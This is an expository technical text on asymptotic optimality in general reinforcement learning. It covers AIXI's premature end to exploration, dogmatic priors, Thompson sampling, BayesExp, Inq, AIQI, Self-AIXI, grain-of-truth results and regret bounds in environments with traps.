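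Leike's proof uses an environment with a junction. One action gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the agent at the junction. The other sends it down a corridor, where it earns nothing until it returns. A corridor entered at step t is long enough that at most 1/t of the agent's remaining discount weight lies beyond its end. With γ = 0.9, the corridor is 44 steps long at t = 100 and 88 at t = 10,000.

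Suppose the agent kept entering corridors for ever:

1. The true value of its policy on entering at step t is at most 1/t, so it falls towards 0.
2. A Bayes-optimal agent eventually predicts the value of its own policy accurately, so the value it expects on entering would fall towards 0 as well.
3. The prior gives the true environment some weight, say 0.001. Since this environment is deterministic and its predictions are always right, the weight never decreases.
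4. In the true environment, staying at the junction is worth 1/2. At every visit to the junction, the agent can therefore expect at least 0.001 × 1/2 = 0.0005 from its best policy.

The agent stays at the junction once the value it expects from entering drops below 0.0005, so it must stop exploring at some point. A different prior can delay this, but every prior that gives the true environment positive weight leads to the same outcome.

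Now consider an environment that matches this one until the agent has given up on corridors, and from then on gives a reward of 1 on every step for the action that used to lead into them. The agent notices no change and keeps receiving 1/2, so it has a gap of 1/2 at every later step. It is therefore not weakly optimal, and so not strongly optimal either. According to Leike, Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent settles for a strategy that seems good enough that it expects to lose more reward by exploring further than it would gain.

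In the earlier example with the safe button, a more patient agent did try the untested alternative, but patience doesn't help here because the corridors get longer as the agent's horizon does. *From AGI to ASI* describes it as natural for AIXI to stop exploring once it is certain enough about its environment, since it explores only when it expects exploration to be useful. In the junction example, however, the agent's accurate predictions cover only the actions it takes, and it can be wrong for ever about an action it no longer takes. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* views stopping more favourably, on the grounds that further exploration may not be worth the risk.

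### A prior that makes almost any policy look best

How much AIXI explores before it stops depends on its prior, and a bad prior can prevent almost all exploration. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct, for any computable policy π, a prior under which AIXI follows π. They call this prior dogmatic because it makes the agent stick to π as if to an ideology, expecting to go to hell (zero reward forever) if it deviates.

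Let ξ be AIXI's usual mixture environment. Leike and Hutter define another environment that gives the same percepts as ξ as long as the agent follows the policy π. Once the agent deviates from π, its reward is 0 forever. They then mix the two environments, giving the punishing one weight 1/2 and ξ weight ε/2, for some small ε. The new mixture still assigns positive weight to every computable environment, as AIXI's prior must.

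While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. These remain 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.9901 and 0.0099 for ε = 0.01. Suppose π has a value of 0.3 under ξ. Continuing to follow π is then worth 0.3, since it has the same value in both parts of the mixture. Any departure earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most 0.0099. The agent therefore follows π and never gets the evidence that would show that departures go unpunished. It is certain to stay with π as long as the value of π under ξ is above 0.01.

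Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, AIXI with the corresponding prior does the same, although random guessing would get half right. In a problem with several slot machines, the agent can get stuck on any machine that pays something on average. An agent that cares only about the next reward is safe in the prediction task because it ignores punishments that begin later.

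AIXI's prior depends on a programming language, so choosing a dogmatic prior amounts to choosing an unusual language. For ε = 0.01, any program in the original language needs only 7 extra bits in the unusual one. Changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors for a system that only predicts a computable sequence, but Leike and Hutter conclude that no such guarantee can exist for AIXI, because its mistaken beliefs affect which data it collects.

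For an agent with a known last step m, a single language can make all policies equally good. Every program in this language begins with m bits, and each bit determines whether the environment swaps the agent's two actions at the corresponding step. The prior treats all combinations of bits as equally likely, so as far as the agent can tell, its choices don't affect what happens before the end. This construction fails if the agent lives past step m and the language stays the same.

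The choice of prior also affects a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. A policy's score is its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the weights come from its own prior. Under another prior, its score can be arbitrarily close to 0 while other policies score almost 1. Leike and Hutter also show that for some priors, a policy that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the highest score.

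These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter regard the languages behind them as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural language. A designer could require short translations to and from some standard language, but would then face the same problem in choosing the standard. This requirement might not even exclude the dogmatic prior for a simple policy such as doing nothing, since the new language would need only a short description of that policy. The definition of AIXI alone therefore does not guarantee that it behaves well, though the result does not show that it would behave badly under an ordinary prior.

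### Every policy is Pareto-optimal

A criterion that does not depend on the prior would avoid this problem. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto-optimal. Leike and Hutter show that every policy, including one that always does nothing, is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments.

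Suppose some policy σ did at least as well as a policy π everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both can produce. Consider an environment that first reproduces this history. If the agent then takes π's action, it receives a reward of 1 on every later step, and if it takes any other action, it receives 0 forever. In this environment π does better than σ, which contradicts the assumption.

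The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program contains only one finite history and one action. For every departure from π, the class contains an environment that punishes it. Leike extends the proof to randomised policies by rewarding an action that π is more likely to take than σ is. He also notes that the environment needs only finitely many states, some of them hidden from the agent, so Pareto optimality is equally uninformative for much smaller classes.

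Leike compares eight notions of optimality and concludes that only asymptotic optimality is both objective and demanding enough to be useful in general environments. Under his assumptions, the others are impossible to achieve, trivial, or dependent on the prior.

### What Bayes-optimality does guarantee

A Bayes-optimal agent learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour if its prior gives positive weight to the true environment. The difference between the value it expects from its policy and the policy's true value goes to zero with probability 1. Leike and Hutter point out that this holds for AIXI whatever universal prior it has. Even an agent with a dogmatic prior eventually predicts accurately how much it will earn by following π, though it may still be wrong about what other policies would earn.

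The self-optimising theorem, which Hutter proved in 2002, gives a condition under which a Bayes-optimal agent becomes optimal in the limit. In its simplest form, the condition is that some policy's gap goes to zero in every environment of the class along every possible infinite history. The Bayes-optimal agent for the class then has the same property. Lattimore and Hutter note that this property is much stronger than strong asymptotic optimality, which concerns only the histories that the agent itself produces.

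Leike states a more general version that allows a different comparison policy at each step t. The history comes from the true environment and some policy, which may differ from all the comparison policies. If, along that history, the gap of the t-th comparison policy at step t goes to zero in every environment of the class, then the gap of the Bayes-optimal policy goes to zero too.

The proof compares weighted sums of gaps. Take the gap of the Bayes-optimal policy in each environment and multiply it by the environment's current weight. No gap is negative, so the term for the true environment is at most as large as the sum of all the terms. This sum is in turn at most as large as the corresponding sum for any comparison policy, because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted value. Therefore

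(weight of the true environment) × (Bayes-optimal policy's gap there) ≤ weighted sum of the comparison policy's gaps

If the true environment has weight 0.2 and the sum on the right is 0.01, the Bayes-optimal policy's gap is at most 0.05. Under the theorem's condition, that sum goes to zero. With probability 1, the weight of the true environment does not go to zero, so the gap must.

The two environments with the long runs of down actions show why the class of all computable environments does not meet the condition. After a history of only up actions, no policy can be nearly optimal in both environments, because it would have to keep taking mostly up actions in the plain environment and begin a long run of down actions in the one with the hidden reward.

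The more general version suggests getting around the problem by letting a different policy explore first and then switching to the Bayes-optimal one. Leike explains that an agent cannot simply do this by itself, because to be sure of a small gap it would have to know when it had explored enough. That depends on the true environment, which the agent does not know.

The condition does hold in finite MDPs where the agent can always reach every state, provided that its effective horizon grows without limit. The comparison policies here ignore everything the agent has learned, explore from scratch and then act on the results. Exploring to any given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, say 10,000. At age one million, an agent with quadratic discounting puts about 1 per cent of its remaining discount weight on the next 10,000 steps, so it loses little by exploring again, and the loss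 shrinks as it ages. An agent with geometric discounting and γ = 0.999 puts more than 99.99 per cent of its remaining weight on the next 10,000 steps at every age. Leike notes that with a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent from ever becoming optimal, even in these simple environments.

A designer thus has a reason to let the horizon grow, but the impossibility result for quadratic discounting is a reason not to let it grow in proportion to the agent's age. Some discount functions make the horizon grow more slowly than that. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, for example, the effective horizon at ε = 0.01 grows roughly as the square root of age and is about 9,200 steps at age one million.

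## Agents that do become optimal in the limit, and how this is proved

A Bayes-optimal agent can stop testing its alternatives too early, while a deterministic agent that keeps testing them forever will repeatedly suffer serious losses. Several agents avoid both problems, most of them by acting partly at random. The proofs that these agents become optimal use a few facts about Bayesian learning, which can be illustrated with an agent choosing between just two hypotheses.

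### What a Bayesian agent is sure to learn

In the earlier example, a button gives a reward with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, and each environment has prior weight 1/2. After a reward, the weight of the 0.9 environment rises to 0.643, and after a miss it falls to 0.167. Under the mixture a reward has probability 0.7, so the expected new weight is 0.7 × 0.643 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.5, the same as before. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. A martingale that stays between fixed bounds converges with probability 1, so the agent's beliefs eventually settle.

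With probability 1, the weight of the true environment does not tend to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proves this using 1 divided by that weight. If the 0.9 environment is the true one, this number starts at 2 and becomes 1.56 after a reward or 6 after a miss. Its expected next value in the true environment is 0.9 × 1.56 + 0.1 × 6 = 2, so it is a martingale too. A martingale that is never negative has a finite limit with probability 1, and the chance that it ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 in 100. The weight of the true environment therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever falling from 0.5 to 0.005.

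In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much stronger result. Suppose every event with probability 0 under the mixture also has probability 0 in the true environment, which always holds when the truth has positive prior weight. Then, with probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any future event goes to zero. The mixture's predictions are said to merge with the truth.

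If 18 of the first 20 presses give a reward, the odds in favour of the 0.9 environment are 1,574 to 1, and the mixture's probability for any future event differs from the true environment's by at most about 0.0006. The difference is largest for events such as "half of all presses will give a reward in the long run", which has probability 0 in the true environment and 0.0006 under the mixture. Merging thus covers the infinite future as well as the next observation. Leike gives the example of an observer who wonders whether all ravens are black. If they are, and the observer's prior gives the true environment positive weight, the observer approaches certainty that no raven of another colour will ever appear, although no finite number of ravens proves it.

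### Why merging covers only the actions taken

In the earlier example, an agent has a safe button and an untried one. It assigns prior weight 1/4 to an environment where the untried button gives reward 1 for ever, and 3/4 to one where that button gives nothing. If the agent presses only the safe button, everything it sees has probability 1 in both environments, so the weights never change and the agent never learns what the untried button does.

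This is consistent with the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, because the theorem compares probabilities of histories, which depend on the policy as well as the environment. Under this policy, every history in which the agent presses the untried button has probability 0. If the policy pressed that button with probability 1/100, an error in the agent's beliefs about the button would change the probabilities of histories by 1/100 of the error's size. The total error could then go to 0 only if the error about the button did too. An agent can therefore extend merging to other actions by giving them positive probability in its policy.

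Knowing how much there is to learn also helps. The information gain from an observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new weights from the old ones. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old weight, weighted by the new weights. For the button with reward probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, a reward yields 0.06 bits and a miss 0.35 bits, so the expected gain is 0.147 bits.

The agent's expected total information gain over all time is at most the entropy of the prior, which is 1 bit for two equal weights. Under the mixture, the expected number of steps on which its expected gain is 0.01 bits or more is therefore at most 100. In an environment with prior weight 1/2, that number is at most 200. In the example of the safe and untried buttons, the prior's entropy is 0.81 bits, and the agent can expect to gain all of it by pressing the untried button once and none by pressing the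 safe one.

Expected information gain also measures how wrong the mixture might be. It equals the weighted average of the divergences between each environment's predictions and the mixture's. In the example with the single button, these divergences are 0.168 and 0.126 bits, and their weighted average is 0.147 bits. If no course of action has a noticeable expected gain, and the true environment's weight stays above some positive constant, then the mixture's predictions must be nearly right for every course of action.

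With infinitely many environments, the entropy of the prior can be infinite, and then it no longer limits the total information. Cohen and colleagues therefore replace AIXI's prior weight of 2 to the power −K with 2 to the power −(1 + ε)K, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The entropy is then finite for any positive ε.

The main agents differ in how they explore, and this affects what their designers can prove.

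| Agent | How it explores | Asymptotic optimality | Condition on the discount function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Acts for one effective horizon as if a randomly drawn environment were the true one | In mean | Finite sum |
| BayesExp | Makes a test that lasts a whole effective horizon whenever it expects to learn enough | Weak | Horizon becomes negligible compared with age |
| Inq | Takes informative actions at random, less often as less remains to be learned | Strong | Bounded horizon |
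| AIQI | Takes random actions at a constant rate | Strong, to within ε | Geometric, or falling faster |

### Optimism in small classes

In a finite class of deterministic environments, an agent needs no randomness to become optimal in the limit. It can assume the most favourable environment that fits its history and follow that environment's optimal policy. With the safe and untried buttons, the agent assumes that the untried button gives a reward of 1, so it presses that button. If it gets no reward, it discards that hypothesis and returns to the safe button.

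With N environments in the class, the agent can earn less than it expects in this way at most N − 1 times. After the last time, it earns exactly what it expects, which is the highest optimal value among the remaining environments. This is at least as high as the true optimal value, so the agent is optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no deterministic agent is strongly optimal doesn't apply here, because it requires a class with hidden rewards that start arbitrarily late.

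Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter developed this approach in a 2015 paper. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites it as one route to asymptotic optimality. In random environments, an optimistic agent has to discard hypotheses that have become too improbable, so it runs a small risk of discarding the true one. The approach extends to compact classes, where finitely many environments approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy. The class of all computable environments is too large for this argument, because an agent there could infinitely often get less reward than it expected.

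### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed this method in 1933 for repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. Leike and colleagues adapt it to general environments as follows:

1. Draw an environment at random, using the current posterior weights as probabilities.
2. Follow that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon.
3. Draw again, using a smaller ε in the definition of the horizon as time passes.

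With the safe and untried buttons, the agent draws the good environment with probability 1/4. If it does, it presses the untried button for 44 steps when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. If the button is bad, the agent gets nothing for all 44 steps, because it does not reconsider before the next draw. After that, the good environment has weight 0 and the agent never presses the button again. If the button is good, the agent eventually finds out, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior and discount factor never does.

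Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The result holds for any discount function with a finite sum, including quadratic discounting, under which no deterministic agent is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. An earlier proof by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, for an agent that resamples at every step, required a finite class and strong assumptions about the posterior and the similarity of the environments.

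The proof considers times late enough that the posterior weights have almost settled and nearly all the weight is on finitely many environments. Merging then ensures that an environment drawn from the posterior very probably gives almost the same predictions as the true one about what follows from the agent's own behaviour.

The proof must extend this agreement from the agent's own mixed behaviour to particular policies. Suppose an environment's weight is never below 0.2. The agent then draws that environment twice in a row with probability at least 0.04, and when it does, it follows the environment's optimal policy throughout the horizon. (Two draws are needed because a horizon that begins between draws can extend past the next one.) Any disagreement about that policy is therefore at most 25 times the disagreement about the agent's own behaviour, so it vanishes too.

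Let μ be the true environment and ρ the one drawn. Suppose that they disagree by at most a small number β about the values of both optimal policies. Then

optimal value in μ ≤ value in ρ of μ's optimal policy + β
≤ optimal value in ρ + β
≤ value in μ of ρ's optimal policy + 2β

The agent is following ρ's optimal policy, so its loss is at most 2β, not counting what happens after the next draw. Leike and colleagues include all the errors and get a bound of 6β, which holds with probability as close to 1 as one likes.

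Cohen and colleagues later misstated the result, writing that Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In 2016, Leike and colleagues proved only convergence in mean, which does not imply weak optimality, and they explicitly left open whether the agent is weakly optimal.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues show this with a version of the earlier unattractive path example, in which staying put pays 1/2 and the path takes two steps. In the environment where the path never opens, an agent that has taken one step does best to turn back, which is worth γ/2. But in every environment where the optimal policy takes the first step, it also takes the second, so the agent goes on, which is worth at most γ²/2. With γ = 0.9, it loses at least 0.045. The agent keeps returning to the path forever, because environments in which the path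 opens later always retain at least their prior weight. Leike and colleagues expect that an agent that draws a new environment at every step could be strongly optimal under strong assumptions about the discount function, but they do not prove it.

Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward. Suppose one button gives a reward of 0.99 and exactly one of 1,000 others gives 1, while the rest give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 and equal weights on the 1,000 cases keeps pressing the first button and loses 0.01 per step. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the others on average before it finds the best one. Even if each test lasted only one step, it would lose about 500 in reward to gain 0.01 per step afterwards.

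A designer can lessen this drawback by adding the mixture environment to the class with a large weight, such as 0.99. Observations do not change this weight, because the mixture's predictions are the average predictions of the rest of the class. The agent then follows the Bayes-optimal policy after 99 per cent of draws, and the remaining draws still provide enough exploration for the theorem to hold.

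### Exploring for information

Thompson sampling only tries actions that are optimal in some environment it considers possible, whereas BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, also explores purely to gain information. At each step, it calculates the largest expected information gain of any policy over the effective horizon. If this gain is above a threshold, which falls slowly towards zero, the agent spends the whole horizon following the policy with the largest gain. Otherwise, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

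The limit on total information also limits how much the agent explores. Suppose the prior has an entropy of 10 bits, the true environment has prior weight 0.1, and the threshold is 0.01 bits. The expected number of exploration phases is then at most 10/0.01 = 1,000 under the mixture, and so at most 1,000/0.1 = 10,000 in the true environment. With γ = 0.999, each phase lasts 4,603 steps, so 10,000 phases take about 46 million steps. This is less than 5 per cent of the first billion steps, and the share falls towards zero as the agent continues. Outside these phases, no policy would give the agent much more information, so the mixture's predictions are nearly correct for every policy and the Bayes-optimal action is nearly optimal.

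With a fixed threshold, the agent would always retain some uncertainty, so the threshold has to keep falling. The number of exploration phases may then grow without limit, but if the threshold falls slowly enough, they still take up a vanishing share of time. Leike and colleagues report that BayesExp is weakly optimal in classes of random environments if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Some such condition is unavoidable because the impossibility results for deterministic agents apply to BayesExp, which is deterministic once it has a rule for breaking ties. Those results also rule out strong optimality in the class of all computable environments.

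Lattimore and Hutter described a weakly optimal agent for deterministic environments in 2011. It keeps a list of the environments that fit its history, acts as if the first one were true, and explores in bursts of random actions. BayesExp replaces these bursts with planned tests and can also handle stochastic environments.

Leike and colleagues note that BayesExp explores its environment class so completely that it learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. Thompson sampling may never learn about actions that are not optimal in any plausible environment. This does not reduce its performance in the limit, so it directs its exploration more closely towards reward.

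### Inq: strong optimality through random expeditions

Cohen and colleagues designed Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, to have a vanishing gap with probability 1. Inq plans "expeditions" of every length m. An expedition is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain from the point where it starts. At each step, Inq may take the next action of an expedition that starts now or of one that started up to m − 1 steps ago. It does so with probability

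min(1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain of the expedition)

where η is a positive constant. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The upper limit on the probability is 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/12 for each stage of a two-step expedition and 1/36 for each stage of a three-step one. Over all lengths and starting points, the limits add up to 1. In the example with the safe and untried buttons and η = 1, Inq presses the untried button with probability at least 1/2 on its first step. Once it has learned the button's reward, no new expedition is expected to yield information, so Inq stops exploring.

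Inq makes a new random choice at every step rather than committing to an expedition in advance, so it completes an expedition only by choosing to continue m times in a row. For m = 10, the probability of this is at most about 4 × 10⁻³¹ for any given starting point. An agent that committed in advance would finish long expeditions more often, but it would have a large gap each time it started one.

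Cohen and colleagues prove strong optimality in the class of all computable environments, including random ones, for a prior with finite entropy. Suppose Inq takes each step of an m-step expedition with probability p. It completes the expedition with probability pᵐ, and by the formula above the expected gain from completing it is at least p/η. Starting the expedition therefore contributes at least pᵐ⁺¹/η to expected information. Because the prior has finite entropy, the total expected information is finite. The sum of pᵐ⁺¹ over all steps therefore has a finite expectation, so p goes to zero with probability 1 for every expedition length m. The limits 1/(m²(m + 1)) keep very long expeditions from adding much to the total probability of exploring, so that total also goes to zero.

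The probability of a given expedition goes to zero only because its expected information gain does. Each expedition is the most informative plan of its length, so the expected information gain of every other plan of that length must also go to zero. For every fixed m, the mixture's predictions therefore eventually become accurate for all possible ways of acting for m steps. The Bayes-optimal action becomes almost optimal, and Inq takes it almost always.

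This last step requires a bounded horizon, meaning that for any ε > 0, some fixed number of time steps m covers all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight at every age. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition. If the horizon grows without bound, accurate predictions over every fixed m are not enough, because the agent may come to care about more distant events faster than it learns to predict them. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would then fail, and more tentatively that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class.

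Inq does not contradict the 2011 theorem that no deterministic agent is strongly optimal. That proof relies on the agent being certain to complete each long run of bad actions it starts. Inq is unlikely to start such a run and unlikely to continue one it has started, so its expected loss becomes small even though it may complete tests repeatedly. The necessary tests grow with the agent's age under quadratic discounting, but the bounded horizon prevents this.

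Exploring at random infinitely often would not be enough. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, independently of its other choices. It explores infinitely often, because the sum of 1/t is infinite. But the probability that it explores on two steps in a row is only about 1/t², which has a finite sum, so it eventually stops making two-step tests. Inq avoids this because its probability of exploring depends on how much it has left to learn rather than on t.

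Inq must be uncomputable for this class, since Cohen and colleagues state that no computable policy, even one that randomizes its actions, is strongly optimal in it. For smaller classes, such as finite ones, Inq can be computable.

### AIQI: predicting rewards without a model of the world

AIXI, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq maintain models of their environment. Kim and Lee introduce Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), which they describe as the first agent without such a model to be proved near-optimal in general environments. AIQI predicts its own future reward directly. For each possible action, it estimates the total discounted reward over the next H steps, assuming that it behaves as usual afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a constant probability τ it picks at random from all its actions.

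The agent needs a record of past returns to learn to make these predictions. A return is the discounted reward over H steps, normalised as before. AIQI rounds each return down to one of M levels, so there are finitely many possible values. It then writes the rounded returns into its history and uses Bayesian prediction to guess the next one.

A return becomes known only H steps later. With H = 3, the return from step 9 depends on the rewards at steps 9, 10 and 11, so the agent cannot use it at step 10. AIQI therefore inserts returns only at every Nth step, where N is at least H. With N = 4, its prediction for step 10 uses the returns from steps 2 and 6, which are both complete by then, and its prediction for step 11 uses those from steps 3 and 7. AIQI keeps N predictors, one for each position in the N-step cycle.

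Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can be strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for any positive ε, meaning that with probability 1 its gap eventually stays below any number greater than ε. For ε below 1/4, no deterministic agent can achieve this in the class of all computable environments, so AIQI must sometimes act at random. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their conditions allow a random action on at most 1 step in 1,000 and require at least 1,000 levels for the returns. H is then 66 steps, and N must be at least 104.

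The proof first uses merging to show that AIQI's predictions become accurate along its own history if the class of return predictors contains the correct one. Because AIQI takes every action with probability at least τ divided by the number of actions, its predictions also become accurate for short sequences of actions that it rarely takes. With two actions and τ = 0.001, the probability of a given action can be as low as 1 in 2,000 per step, so the bound on the error grows by a factor of 2,000 with each step of the sequence. Over the 39 steps that the parameters above require, the bound grows by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, so the proof guarantees nothing until the predictions are extraordinarily accurate.

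Once the predictions are accurate, AIQI's next action is nearly the best one, given how AIQI will behave later. This does not yet make it optimal, because a good action may look bad to an agent that will follow it up badly. Kim and Lee close this hole with an inequality:

gap now ≤ loss from the choice of the next action + γ × expected gap at the next step

The expected gap is for the action where optimal behaviour and AIQI's own differ most. Repeating the inequality for L steps leaves a sum of small one-step losses and a remainder of at most γᴸ. N has to be larger than H so that the predictors can cover these L hypothetical future steps. For ε = 0.1, at most 0.02 of the gap comes from the remainder, 0.06 from rounding, cutting off the returns and random actions combined, and 0.02 from prediction errors.

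The proof relies on the constant rate of random actions, which also keeps the guaranteed gap from optimal value above zero. Kim and Lee extend the result from geometric discounting to discount functions that fall at least as fast, which keeps the effective horizon bounded. They also show that AIQI eventually comes within ε of the highest value achievable in the mixture environment, given its own history. In this sense it approximates AIXI without building AIXI's model.

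### Learning from somebody else's data

By the self-optimising theorem, AIXI becomes optimal on histories generated by another policy whenever some policy can do so in every environment in the class. Kim and Lee show that AIQI lacks this property by constructing a case in which such a policy exists but AIQI does not become optimal.

In a simple version of their example, the agent takes two actions in each round and then receives a reward. The reward is 1 for taking action 1 twice, 0 for starting with action 1 and then switching, and 0.2 for starting with any other action. The data come from a policy that, after starting with action 1, repeats it only a tenth of the time. In these data, the average reward for starting with action 1 is 0.1, which is less than 0.2, so AIQI learns to start with a different action. An agent with an accurate model of the rules would take action 1 twice and receive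 a reward of 1.

If AIQI generated the data itself, it would learn that when its first action is 1, repeating that action yields more reward than switching. It would then usually repeat action 1, which would raise the observed return from starting with it. AIQI's guarantee depends on this kind of self-correction, which data from a fixed policy do not provide.

### What the proof changes for Self-AIXI

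Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues published in 2023, combines a model of the environment with a model of the agent's own policy. It estimates how much reward it will receive after each action if it then behaves as its self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate instead of searching for the best plan.

The original optimality proof needed an assumption called off-policy sensibility, which concerns the agent's estimates for behaviour other than its own. Kim and Lee cite Cole Wyeth's 2025 criticism that assumptions in the proof lack justification, and they replace those assumptions by making the agent take a random action with constant probability τ. If the true environment and the agent's actual policy both have positive weight in its models, the two models' combined predictions merge with what really happens. The rest of the proof is almost the same as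 for AIQI, but somewhat simpler because actions and observations are available immediately and need no periodic insertion.

The modified Self-AIXI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, where ε depends on τ. The result does not show that the original version, which takes no random actions, becomes optimal.

### The grain of truth problem

Merging requires that the agent's prior gives positive weight to the true environment. This condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to satisfy when the environment contains other agents of the same kind. If two AIXI agents play a game, each agent's environment includes the other, which is uncomputable, so the true environment lies outside the class of computable environments that AIXI considers. Adding AIXI to the class doesn't generally help, because the Bayes-optimal agent for the larger class may again lie outside it.

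AIQI and Self-AIXI face this problem even when they are alone. AIQI's class of predictors has to contain the correct distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy, but that policy depends on the predictors.

Leike solves the problem with reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that also appeared in the procrastination paradox. A program can query such an oracle about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed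 to answer at random.

With such an oracle, a class of policies can contain every computable policy as well as the Bayes-optimal policies for environments made up of members of the same class. Leike constructs such an oracle that is limit-computable. Agents in this class must be able to break ties at random, which is why Kim and Lee allow AIQI to do so.

A grain of truth lets an agent learn to predict the other agents, but that is not enough to play well against them. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players with a grain of truth approach an ε-Nash equilibrium in a repeated game whose payoffs they know. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. But in an unknown environment, a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring too early and never find its best response.

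Leike therefore uses Thompson sampling and proves that the agents converge to ε-Nash equilibria in any unknown computable environment with several agents. Each agent can treat the others as part of its environment, so the result for a single agent applies to each of them. Because Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, the probability that every agent is within ε of its best response goes to 1. Kim and Lee prove a stronger form of convergence for AIQI. With probability 1, there is a time after which every agent stays within ε of its best response.

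In 2025 Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor brought these results together in *Limit-computable grains of truth for arbitrary computable extensive-form (un)known games*. They recover Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result for known repeated games, use Thompson sampling for unknown ones, and apply the construction to agents that predict their own behaviour instead of planning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also studies agents that predict their own actions together with the rest of the world. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do.

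All of these constructions require the agents to share one oracle, or a common approximation to it. The equilibrium they reach may also be a poor one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always defect are in a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by cooperating alone, even though both would do better if they both cooperated.

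## Irreversible mistakes and the danger of trying everything

The guarantees for Thompson sampling, Inq and AIQI are relative to the best policy available from the agent's current position. An agent that makes an irreversible mistake early on can still meet this standard, even though its regret keeps growing.

### Regret and the two doors

Leike defines a policy's regret after m steps as the highest expected undiscounted total reward that any policy could have collected in those steps, minus the policy's own expected total. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than m, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

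In the earlier example with two unmarked doors, one leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and the other to 0 forever. If the agent opens the left door with probability p, its regret after m further steps is (1 − p)m when the left door is the good one and pm when the right door is. The two regrets add up to m, so in at least one of the two worlds the regret is m/2 or more. Either choice counts as asymptotically optimal, though.

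The impossibility arises because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, not because of chance. If a fair coin within a single environment determined which door was good, no policy could get more than m/2 in expectation, and either choice would have zero regret.

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how researchers often avoid the problem by dividing time into episodes. Some reset the environment after every episode. Others let it continue, but compare the agent in each episode with the best policy given the agent's earlier actions. By this measure, falling into a trap in episode 3 adds no regret from episode 4 onwards, because the best policy is stuck in the trap too. Kosoy adds that algorithms with low regret of this kind in broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

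### Worlds where mistakes can be repaired

Most other regret bounds assume that there are no traps. The assumption comes in several strengths.

| Condition on an MDP | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ergodic, in the strict sense | The agent keeps returning to every state, whatever its policy |
| Communicating | From every state, some policy can reach every other state |
| Weakly communicating | The same, except for states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy |

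Some papers call an MDP ergodic when it is only communicating. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that in a communicating MDP the best average reward is the same from every starting state. A mistake therefore loses only the time needed to get back. The diameter D measures this time as the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get between the two states that are furthest apart.

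Leike reports a bound by Peter Auer and colleagues that limits regret after T steps to about D × S × √(A × T), for S states and A actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. With D = 20, S = 10 and A = 4, the bound is 400,000 after a million steps, or 40 per cent of the maximum reward. After 100 million steps it is 4 million, or 4 per cent of the maximum. No algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(D × S × A × T), which for the same values is about 280,000 after 100 million steps.

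The upper bound is informative only once it is below T, which takes 160,000 steps in this example. If the agent needed 10,000 steps to escape from one of the states, the bound would become informative only after at least 40 billion steps. If the environment contains a trap, D is infinite and the bound is never informative.

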